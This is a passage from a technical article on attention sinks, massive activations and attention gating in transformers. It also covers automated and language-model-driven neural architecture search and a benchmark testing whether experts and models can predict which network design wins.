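|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, equal scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |
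| Nothing relevant, all scores lowered | −10, −10, −10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Nothing relevant, first token as sink | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.06 |
| "cat" is relevant | 5, 9, 0 | 0.018, 0.982, 0.0001 | 5.9 |

Lowering every score by the same amount changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head can produce an output near zero only by attending mostly to a token whose value is near zero. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

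*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) puts this into a formula. If the sink has weight $a_0$ and a value close to zero, then

$$\text{output} \approx (1-a_0)\times(\text{weighted average of the other tokens' values})$$

In the third row, this is 0.013 × 4.5, or 0.06. The sink therefore works like a gate that closes when $a_0$ approaches 1.

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, attention without it should have none. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with separate sigmoids, whose weights can all be small at once, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives a proof for an artificial task. One token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. As the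 error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. Any weight on ordinary tokens would force their values toward zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could then no longer output their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

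Ran-Milo chose a task that requires heads to output nothing most of the time. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows that whether ordinary training requires this depends on the loss. An eight-layer softmax model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when the loss covered every position, but 4.9% when the loss covered only the position of the final answer. The two versions were about equally accurate. Both used the same softmax, so the sum-to-one rule alone does not produce a large sink. Training must also penalize heads for output that isn't useful.

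Sinks may form without softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also dominates the later layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in such models. The findings may differ because of how sinks were measured, since a model without attention has no attention weights to read directly.

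Sinks with similar attention weights can also do different things, so the weights alone aren't enough to tell what a sink does. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), some suppress a head's output, as in the example, while others have a sizable value and so add the same update to many tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists other proposed functions, including keeping tokens from blending into one another over many layers.

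### A few enormous numbers

Sinks usually occur together with a second structure that nobody designed, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Among roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B for a short text, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. At most four numbers were extremely large. They always occupied the same two entries, or channels, of a token's vector and appeared only at the first token and the first period or line break.

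To find out whether the model used them, Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting four ordinary numbers to zero did no harm. When they instead set the extreme numbers to their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy hardly changed, from 68.95% to 68.94%. The model relies on these numbers being large but not on any information they carry about the text, so they behave like a constant bias.

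These two interventions show what a finished model depends on. A third experiment tested whether training produces the large numbers because attention lacks a bias. If so, a model given a bias should not produce them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues supplied one by giving every head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token, then trained the model from scratch. The large numbers never appeared, and the model performed as well as an ordinary one. Adding a special token at the start of each text, as Xiao and colleagues had suggested for sinks, did not prevent the large numbers.

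### Thirty ways to add a gate

If a sink is a makeshift gate, a real gate should replace it. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had already added gates to attention to help heads "do nothing," and found fewer extreme values in text and image encoders. Alibaba's Qwen team later ran a much larger comparison with a broader aim. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested over 30 variants to find out where a gate helps most and why. Their gate multiplies a signal $Y$, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token's vector $X$:

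$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. They tried it at five positions in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

| What the gate multiplies | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| Queries | 5.981 |
| Keys | 6.016 |
| Values | 5.820 |
| Each head's weighted average | 5.761 |
| Combined output of all heads | 6.017 |

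The best gate added 201 million parameters. Adding 16 query heads instead took the same number of parameters but only lowered perplexity to 5.953. A smaller gate, with one value per head, added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

The comparison suggested that gating helps by adding a nonlinear step between a head's value and output matrices. An ordinary head multiplies each token's vector by the value matrix, averages the results and multiplies the average by the output matrix. Without a nonlinear step between them, the two matrices act as a single, more restricted one. The two successful gate positions are the only ones that add a nonlinear step there. Qiu and colleagues then tested this idea by inserting other nonlinear steps without a gate. Normalizing each head's output lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the gate's improvement, but applying the Swish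 function there only lowered it to 5.975. A third variant added a learned linear function of the token's vector to each head's output, with no nonlinear step, and still lowered perplexity to 5.882, so nonlinearity is unlikely to be the whole reason.

Qiu and colleagues' second explanation was sparsity. In the best model the gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116. The team varied the sparsity and measured sinks and large values together.

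| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Same, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On each head's output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On each head's output, limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

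The most informative row is the last, where the gate has as many parameters as the best one and still depends on the input, but can't close. Half the improvement in perplexity disappeared and the sink returned almost completely. This is good evidence that sinks substitute for a gate that can close, but weaker evidence about why perplexity improved, because restricting the gate's range also makes it less nonlinear.

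The table also shows that removing the sink did not cause the models' improvement in predicting text. The shared gate achieved 85% of that improvement while leaving 30% of the attention on the first token.

Qiu and colleagues also trained ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward layers to keep the size constant. The gate's advantage was smaller here, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion tokens, but training had fewer sudden jumps in the loss. In another setting, the ungated model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated one trained well. Gating helped most with texts longer than those in training. On a test with 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7, though they were nearly equal at 32,000 tokens before their context windows were extended. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt badly to changes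 in the positional encoding, but say they have no rigorous theory of this.

### Where the large values come from

Several groups traced the large values through trained models in 2026 and found much the same thing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the values to one early layer in each model it examines, where normalization and the feed-forward layer together amplify the first token. The values persist because each later layer only adds to the residual stream.

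*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the amplification works. The feed-forward layers in these models are gated, so they multiply two projections of the same input. In the layer responsible, some of these projections point in nearly the same direction, and for the affected tokens the Swish function leaves its input almost unchanged. The output therefore grows with the square of the input's component in that direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar quadratic formula and shows that a single channel of the layer's input controls whether the large values appear.

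The first token triggers the amplifier because it can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear transformation to it in every text, which pushes it in the critical direction. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that, in seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced large values when placed first.

Normalization then turns the large values into a sink. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Dividing by the root mean square, about 47, turns the two large entries into 55 and 32 and the others into around 0.004. The attention layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, and computes almost the same key. A head can learn queries that match this key whenever it has nothing else to attend to.

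### Training the two apart

This account explains how large values lead to sinks in existing models, but it doesn't show whether sinks can form without them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
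| Extra normalization after each part of a block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

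Dynamic Tanh removed most of the large values but produced more sinks. Counting the loss only at later positions made the values ten times larger and left far fewer sinks, so neither the large values nor the sinks require the other. The large values don't require a gated feed-forward layer either, since models with an ungated GELU layer still reached values of 3,369.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues think that sinks help attention heads concentrate on nearby words by giving them a way to ignore distant ones. The loss experiment fits this explanation, since removing short contexts from training also removed most sinks. Small heads may have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key distinct from all the others.

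Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest channels of trained models at fixed, ordinary values throughout the network. The effect on attention sinks differed across architectures. Attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 55% in GPT-2, and rose from 64% to 71% in Pythia-410m. Predictions became much worse in all three models, so GPT-2 and Pythia also depend on these channels, but apparently not for their sinks.

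Li attributes the contrast to the type of normalization and positional encoding. Llama normalizes without subtracting the mean and rotates all of each query and key, while the other two models do neither. But those two models are also much smaller and had different training data, and Li used only eight texts. Training otherwise identical models with each kind of normalization would test the attribution properly. The Llama result doesn't contradict the training experiments, because a finished model can depend on large values even if it could have learned to work without them.

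### Weight decay and the optimizer

Causation may also run in the other direction during training. Yihong Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that sinks encourage large activations. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them, and their sum can be very large. During backpropagation, normalization divides this gradient by the overall size of the token's activations, so larger activations make the gradient smaller. When the researchers weakened the gradients that pass through the value vectors, the large activations shrank but the sinks remained.

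This would explain an odd result from Qiu and colleagues, in which gating the values nearly eliminated the large activations but left a sizable sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) explains the best gate's success in a similar way. The gate reduces each later token's contribution to the gradient at the sink's value, even if the attention weights stay the same. Large values could therefore produce sinks whenever the model runs, and sinks could make large values more likely to develop during training.

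Protection from gradients explains why a large value is useful but not what limits its size. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Most language models train with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that changes each weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. The symbol $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has divided it by a running measure of its usual size, so a small but persistent gradient can still move a weight quickly. For the weights that produce the large values in Pythia-410m, the gradient is far too weak to counteract weight decay before this division but strong enough after it.

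Growth should therefore stop where the two forces balance. In models of 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that the peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halves the peak. When they restarted training near the peak, the typical size of activations kept rising without weight decay and fell with it. The balance does not explain the later decline of the largest value, which began while the weights that produce it were still growing.

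In the 7-billion-parameter models, removing weight decay tripled the largest activation but made sinks less common. Gu and colleagues also found that sinks became more common with more weight decay, with the share of heads that had them rising from 15% to 41% as weight decay increased from 0 to 0.5. Very high weight decay ruined both the model and its sinks.

Chance partly determines which channels become large. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed had no channels in common among their top three. The channels that would end up large were determined by about step 4,000 of 143,000, but McClendon and colleagues could not find what distinguishes them from channels that start out large and later collapse.

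### Induction heads

Researchers also found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, by inspecting trained models. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dalloway" and makes it a more likely next word. To make this possible, a head in an earlier layer adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described such heads in detail in 2022.

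Induction heads also show how a sink can work as an off switch. In Li's experiments, three induction heads in GPT-2 put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. When Li fed the models a random sequence twice, induction heads switched to copying during the second pass. This resembles the behavior in Ran-Milo's artificial task.

Copying is useful because real text often repeats names and phrases, which plausibly explains why training favors induction heads. This usefulness doesn't explain how gradient descent assembles the two steps or why particular heads become induction heads, so some researchers have called for interpretability work on training itself. A head's behavior also doesn't show how much the model depends on it. Li tested whether measurements of a head's attention pattern or weights could predict the damage from removing it, and none could in any of the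 three models.

### What a designer can use

A description of a trained model can be enough to improve how people run it. Xiao and colleagues got existing models to process 4 million tokens without further training by keeping four extra tokens in memory, and they did not need to know why sinks form to do this. Anyone compressing a model can learn from Mingjie Sun and colleagues' results that rounding off a handful of numbers could ruin it.

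Choosing a new architecture is harder, because correlations among trained models can mislead designers. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate from a low setting to a good one, the share of heads with sinks rose from 19% to 52% and perplexity fell from 11.8 to 10.0. Larger heads also brought more sinks and better predictions. But the gated model reached the same perplexity of 10.0 with sinks in 4.5% of heads, so a designer who had seen only the first two results might have encouraged sinks when they weren't needed.

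Knowing what a sink does suggests possible replacements but doesn't determine which are worth using. The Chinese developer MiniMax tried a learned sink, an extra entry that can absorb attention weight in place of a real token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink took over in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of the final design because it added parameters and complexity without fully replacing the first-token sink.

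## Automated architecture search: finding designs without explaining them

The Qwen team found its attention gate by comparing more than 30 variants, each of which a person had to think of and program. In neural architecture search, a computer both proposes and tests the variants. The search requires a score for each design but not an explanation of why it works. This method produced Swish, the activation function in SwiGLU.

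### The three parts of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into a space, a method and an evaluation.

The search space is the set of designs that the computer may consider. One space that researchers have studied contains small recurrent units for predicting text. A unit has eight nodes, and each node takes the output of one earlier node and applies tanh, ReLU, the sigmoid or no function. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, which gives $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion units. People fix everything else about the network in advance.

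The search method picks which designs to try. It can draw them at random, alter the best ones found so far, or train a second network to propose them.

The evaluation method estimates how good each design is. On a standard image task, fully training a design took about four hours on one GPU (graphics chip). Stopping weak candidates early cut the average to 19 minutes. Weight sharing, in which all candidates use the same weights, cut it to less than a minute. But faster estimates can rank designs wrongly. When Li and Talwalkar retrained four designs on CIFAR-10, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest error after 600.

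### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small recurrent network, the controller, to propose image classifiers for CIFAR-10. Each round had four steps:

1. The controller produces a design as a sequence of choices. For every layer it picks the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into this one.
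2. The computer builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 pictures.
3. It measures accuracy on 5,000 other pictures, takes the best of the last five passes and cubes it. The result is the reward $R$. Cubing stretches differences near the top, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.73 and 0.86.
4. The controller's parameters $\theta$ move in a direction that makes the choices in high-reward designs more likely.

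For a batch of $m$ designs with $T$ choices each, that direction is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $a_t$ is the $t$-th choice in a design and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The factor $(R_k-b)$ is the same for every choice in a design. If a network does well because of its third layer, the update also favors whatever the controller happened to choose for the ninth. Over thousands of networks these accidents tend to average out, but the procedure never isolates the reason for a success.

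With four options each for height, width and number of filters, a layer has 64 possible forms, so 15 layers allow about $10^{27}$ designs before counting the connections between them. The controller tried 12,800 of these designs. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the search time as two weeks, which comes to about 11,000 GPU-days.

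The first search found a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. DenseNet, a family of human-designed networks, had reached 3.74%. To close the gap, Zoph and Le themselves placed layers that shrink the image at two fixed depths and had the controller choose 13 blocks of three layers, which lowered the error to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The final network had 37 million parameters, 10 million more than the DenseNet it narrowly beat. Another DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le had also decided beforehand that every network would use ReLU and batch normalization.

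Zoph and Le later tested the 15-layer network by changing its skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next one. Removing them all raised the error to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other raised it only to 5.56%. The skip connections clearly mattered, but designers had known since the residual networks of 2015 that they help.

A second search produced a recurrent unit for predicting text. A model using it had a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Zoph and Le also compared this search with a random search, and the controller's designs were better.

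### Swish

Activation functions were a natural target for automated search because designers had little theory to guide them. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) introduces Swish by quoting a textbook's remark that the design of hidden units lacks "definitive guiding theoretical principles."

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) built their search space from 25 functions of one number, such as the square, the sine and the sigmoid, and 10 ways of combining two numbers. The simplest candidates apply two of the 25 functions to the input and combine the results. That gives 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough to test them all. Chaining several of these formulas gives around $10^{12}$ candidates, which they searched with a controller like the one from 2016. They tested each candidate by substituting it for ReLU in a 20-layer residual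 network and training the network briefly on CIFAR-10.

The best function was

$$f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

where $\beta$ is either fixed or learned. SwiGLU uses $\beta = 1$.

Finding Swish took less invention than this suggests. The search's 10 ways of combining two numbers included $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$, a gate that becomes Swish when both inputs are $x$. Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed the version with $\beta = 1$, which they designed by hand for reinforcement learning. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with it, but calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search. GELU, from 2016, also has a similar shape.

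Ramachandran and colleagues then tested Swish in much larger networks. Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, is an older smooth function that always rises. The image results are percentages of ImageNet pictures classified correctly, and the first two rows give the median of three runs.

| Task and model | ReLU | Softplus | Swish, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
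| Images, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Images, MobileNet | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Images, Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| English to German (BLEU), Transformer | 27.8 | 23.6 | 28.0 |

Ramachandran and colleagues proposed an explanation for Swish's performance after they had the results. Unlike ReLU, Swish dips below zero for moderately negative inputs before returning toward it. In a trained network, a large share of the inputs fell in this dip, which they took as a sign that the dip is important. Their own table casts doubt on this, because Softplus has no dip, yet it beat ReLU in all four image classifiers and came close to Swish in the larger ones. Softplus did badly at translation, but it also differs from Swish in other ways, such as never producing a negative output. Flattening only the dip and retraining would be a fairer test.

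*Stochastic Adaptive Activation Function* (2022) gives a more formal account. It derives a family of functions that includes Swish from a rule for sampling a layer's inputs, and presents this as the theoretical reason for the search's result. The derivation is another way to arrive at the formula, but it doesn't show that networks train better because of the sampling rule. That explanation would also have to account for Shazeer's finding that Swish without a gate was slightly worse than ReLU in a language model.

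### The random-search check

Papers on new search methods had usually compared them with very weak random searches, which tried one design in one case and 8 or 24 in another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly as much computation as DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent to choose among designs.

They tried two versions of random search. The first trains many random designs for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. The second trains a single set of weights shared by all designs. Each training step picks a random design and updates only the weights that design uses. The trained weights are then used to rank thousands of random designs.

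| Method | Text, perplexity | CIFAR-10, error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in an earlier paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, a trained controller | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

DARTS did slightly better than the weight-sharing search on images and slightly worse on text, but these differences are about as large as the variation between repeats. A second run of the weight-sharing search scored 56.5 on text, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error. The published ENAS score for text was doubtful, since Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it and another group's attempt gave 58.6. None of the 12 recent papers that Li and Talwalkar checked supplied everything needed to repeat its search exactly.

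If random draws do nearly as well as a trained controller, most of the performance comes from what the two share: the search space, the training recipe and a way to weed out bad candidates, all of which people designed. In the image space, the overall plan of stacked, repeated cells was fixed, and every operation except "no connection" was a kind of convolution or pooling that designers already used. A space like this contains many good networks and few very bad ones. Designers had therefore built much of what they learned from earlier trial and error into the space before the search began.

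Selection was still useful, because random search had to pick its winner from hundreds or thousands of designs. Clever methods can also help. In Zoph and Le's space of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ recurrent units, the controller beat random search. But on text, a standard recurrent network with well-tuned hyperparameters also scored 56.3, and a human-designed one scored 54.4, better than any design the searches found.

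### Language models as designers

A language model that writes code can propose designs outside any fixed list. Its prior knowledge comes from its training data and instructions rather than from such a list.

Xu, Liu and colleagues built such a system, ASI-Arch, and described it in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). It started from DeltaNet, a human-designed model, and searched for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention is a substitute for ordinary attention, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The system's Researcher module receives code and results from earlier designs, along with summaries drawn from about 100 papers, and writes new code. The Engineer trains the new model and fixes programming errors. The Analyzer compares the result with closely related designs and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

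The system trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. A third of each design's score came from a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

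In the table, higher is better except for perplexity. Mamba2 is a human-designed competitor.

| Model, 1.3 billion parameters | Perplexity, Wikipedia | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best design found | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
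| Average of the five | 16.18 | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, nearly three times Mamba2's improvement of 0.34. Both numbers are small for tests this noisy. Gated DeltaNet predicted text better than DeltaNet but scored 0.58 points lower, and a single set of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 of that. The best design also gained 1.52 points on the tests that guided the search but only 0.25 on the new ones, so some of its lead probably came from choosing designs by their scores on the first group. The perplexities are more convincing, since all five designs beat all three human-designed models, though one of the five did so only barely.

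The five models also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. A comparison with equal computing resources would narrow their lead.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to extract over 5,000 mentions of components from the designs' written descriptions. The best 105 designs relied mostly on gating and convolution, while the others more often used exotic mechanisms, such as ones borrowed from physics. The share of ideas classified as original was 6.6% among the best designs and 10.4% among the rest.

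This agrees with the evidence for gates in feed-forward and attention layers, but it isn't independent confirmation. The rating scale gave DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet 10, which may have led the language model to favor gates. New designs also inherited parts from successful parents, so a gate that helped once could appear in dozens of descendants. The count also covers only what the descriptions mention, which may differ from what made the code work.

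### Motivations written after the code

Every ASI-Arch design comes with a "motivation", an explanation that the language model writes after the code. Its instructions are to read the existing code, write the new code and "only then provide the motivation explaining your implementation."

The model may still have reasoned about the design beforehand, since the same instructions require it to study earlier results and ground every change in theory. Xu and colleagues had the model write the code and motivation together because a separate programmer tends to stray from the description. Writing them together makes the motivation a better description of the code but weaker evidence of what led to the design.

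The motivation comes after the design but before the training run, so it can include a prediction. Benchmark results could then disprove, for example, a claim that a new gate will improve recall over long distances. The Analyzer is also instructed to compare expectations with results. A count of how often the expectations came true across the 1,773 designs would be a rare large-scale test of design reasoning, but the paper doesn't report one.

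The paper does report a smaller test, in which the system condensed the 105 best designs into general rules about gating, routing and stability, then applied them to three other model families. The chosen variants improved average scores by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which is the closest relative of DeltaNet and had the most room to improve. These results are some evidence that the rules apply beyond DeltaNet, although picking one variant from several candidates somewhat inflates the gains.

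### Agents that edit training code

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, released autoresearch, a much simpler system. An agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss improves. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the time needed to reach GPT-2's quality fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Many of the changes were not architectural. Garry's List describes a run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes, most of them to numbers such as batch size, learning rates and the length of attention windows.

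Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, measured the effects of architectural and hyperparameter changes separately, in 3,106 runs with models of about 9 million parameters. One agent could edit everything and another only the hyperparameters. On English text, the hyperparameter-only agent reduced the loss from 1.153 to 1.147, and the agent that could edit everything reduced it to 1.123. On strings of characters that describe molecules, the hyperparameter-only agent did better, reaching 0.581 against 0.586. On English text, the unrestricted agent's advantage over random architecture search was not statistically significant, though the comparison used only five runs of one and three of the other.

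The agent settled on different architectures for text, molecules and proteins. To test whether each kind of data needs its own design, Wijaya trained each architecture on the other kinds. None did more than 1% worse than the design found for that data, so the differences mostly reflected which changes the agent had happened to try first. But the 1% limit is generous. On proteins, all the search methods finished within 0.3% of one another, so a design was unlikely to fail the test there. The worst transfer, a protein architecture on English text, lost 0.8%, nearly a third of what the whole search had gained on that text.

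Gated feed-forward layers were among the changes that helped everywhere. Wijaya describes the agent as converging on them independently, but the training data of its language model, GPT-5.4, very likely included the papers that introduced them. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models' proposals often cluster around a few patterns from their training data. To counter this, it uses a conventional algorithm to choose the direction of the search and a language model to fill in the details. This method beat existing search methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.68 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

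*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Classical algorithms consistently beat agents based on language models at tuning a fixed list of settings in autoresearch. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with frontier models from early 2026. A combination of the two approaches did best, and it needed a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answers no, based on early evidence from a test named InnovationEval.

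### What a record of failures can explain

An architecture search produces a winning design and its score. Researchers did the ablation of the skip connections, the guess about Swish's dip and the transfer tests on molecules in addition to the search. Some newer systems may make diagnosis part of the search itself. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that examines a network's internal state during training, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. If the agent recorded its diagnosis before each change, there would be a stated reason for the change, which the next stretch of training could contradict.

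Searches can also help by recording failed designs, which papers about hand-made designs often leave out. In the search that found Swish, Ramachandran and colleagues could see from the failures, but not from Swish itself, that activation functions containing division usually did badly. They explained that the output explodes when the denominator is close to zero. Consistent with this, division worked when the denominator could not approach zero, as with the hyperbolic cosine, which is never less than 1, or when the numerator also approached zero.

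Such records need careful reading, because a design can fail for reasons unrelated to its architecture, such as an unsuitable learning rate or too little training. When Wijaya trained 20 designs for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54. Agents and controllers also stop trying a component that performs poorly early on, so their logs contain little evidence of how it would have done in other combinations. Random search keeps testing every component alongside many different partners, so its log is better for estimating what each component contributes.

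## How well experts and language models predict which design will win

An architecture search trains thousands of networks because nobody can calculate in advance which will do best. People who design networks by hand can't train that many, so they first guess which candidates are worth training. Researchers use the word "intuition" for this ability to predict what a change will do before testing it. Someone can have good intuition without being able to give the correct reason for a prediction.

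Intuition in this sense can be measured by comparing predictions with the results of experiments run afterwards. An expert or language model can be asked to pick the best of several designs, rank them or predict their scores. The outcomes must be new, because a language model's training data may include published results.

### Five hundred small experiments

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using new datasets generated from formulas. Each of its 500 questions describes one dataset and three training recipes, in words and in code, and asks which recipe will end with the lowest test loss. One task is to fit the curve $\sin(2\pi x) - \tanh(2\tanh 2x)$, and another is to separate two interleaved spirals.

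A recipe consists of a network and an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Only the architecture varies in 170 questions, only the optimizer in 168, and both in 162. When architectures differ, the largest network has at most twice as many parameters as the smallest, which limits how much size alone can determine the answer.

Ren and colleagues trained every recipe with ten random seeds. They kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat the best run of either rival, so random variation in training can't explain a wrong answer. With three recipes to choose from, guessing would score 33%.

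| | Optimizer | Architecture | Both vary | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 58% | 85% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 61% | 81% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 38% | 77% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 52% | 58% | 60.2% |
| Best researcher (50 questions) | 75% | 64% | 58% | 66.0% |

Optimizer questions are easier partly because they can often be answered with a short calculation. Training lasts 256 to 2,048 steps, so the network is usually still learning when training ends, and the optimizer that has moved the weights furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. Adam, a common optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, or $\eta T$ over $T$ steps. Adagrad, an older optimizer, takes steps that shrink over time and add up to about $2\eta\sqrt{T}$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the total is about 1 for Adam and 0.06 for Adagrad.

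More capable models are not always better at architecture questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 38%, which guessing would match about one time in ten, and the much older GPT-4o did better. Newer models may know more about what helps large networks in long training runs, and could wrongly apply it to small networks trained briefly. Training the same recipes for much longer would test this explanation. If it is right, the newer models' answers should then be correct more often.

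### Correcting for guesses

Ren and colleagues also varied the number of options, $k$, from two to ten. Accuracy roughly followed

$$\mathrm{acc}(k) \approx a + \frac{1-a}{k}$$

The idea is that a model knows the answer to a share $a$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. For 76% accuracy with three options,

$$0.76 = a + \frac{1-a}{3}, \qquad a = \frac{0.76 - 0.333}{0.667} \approx 0.64$$

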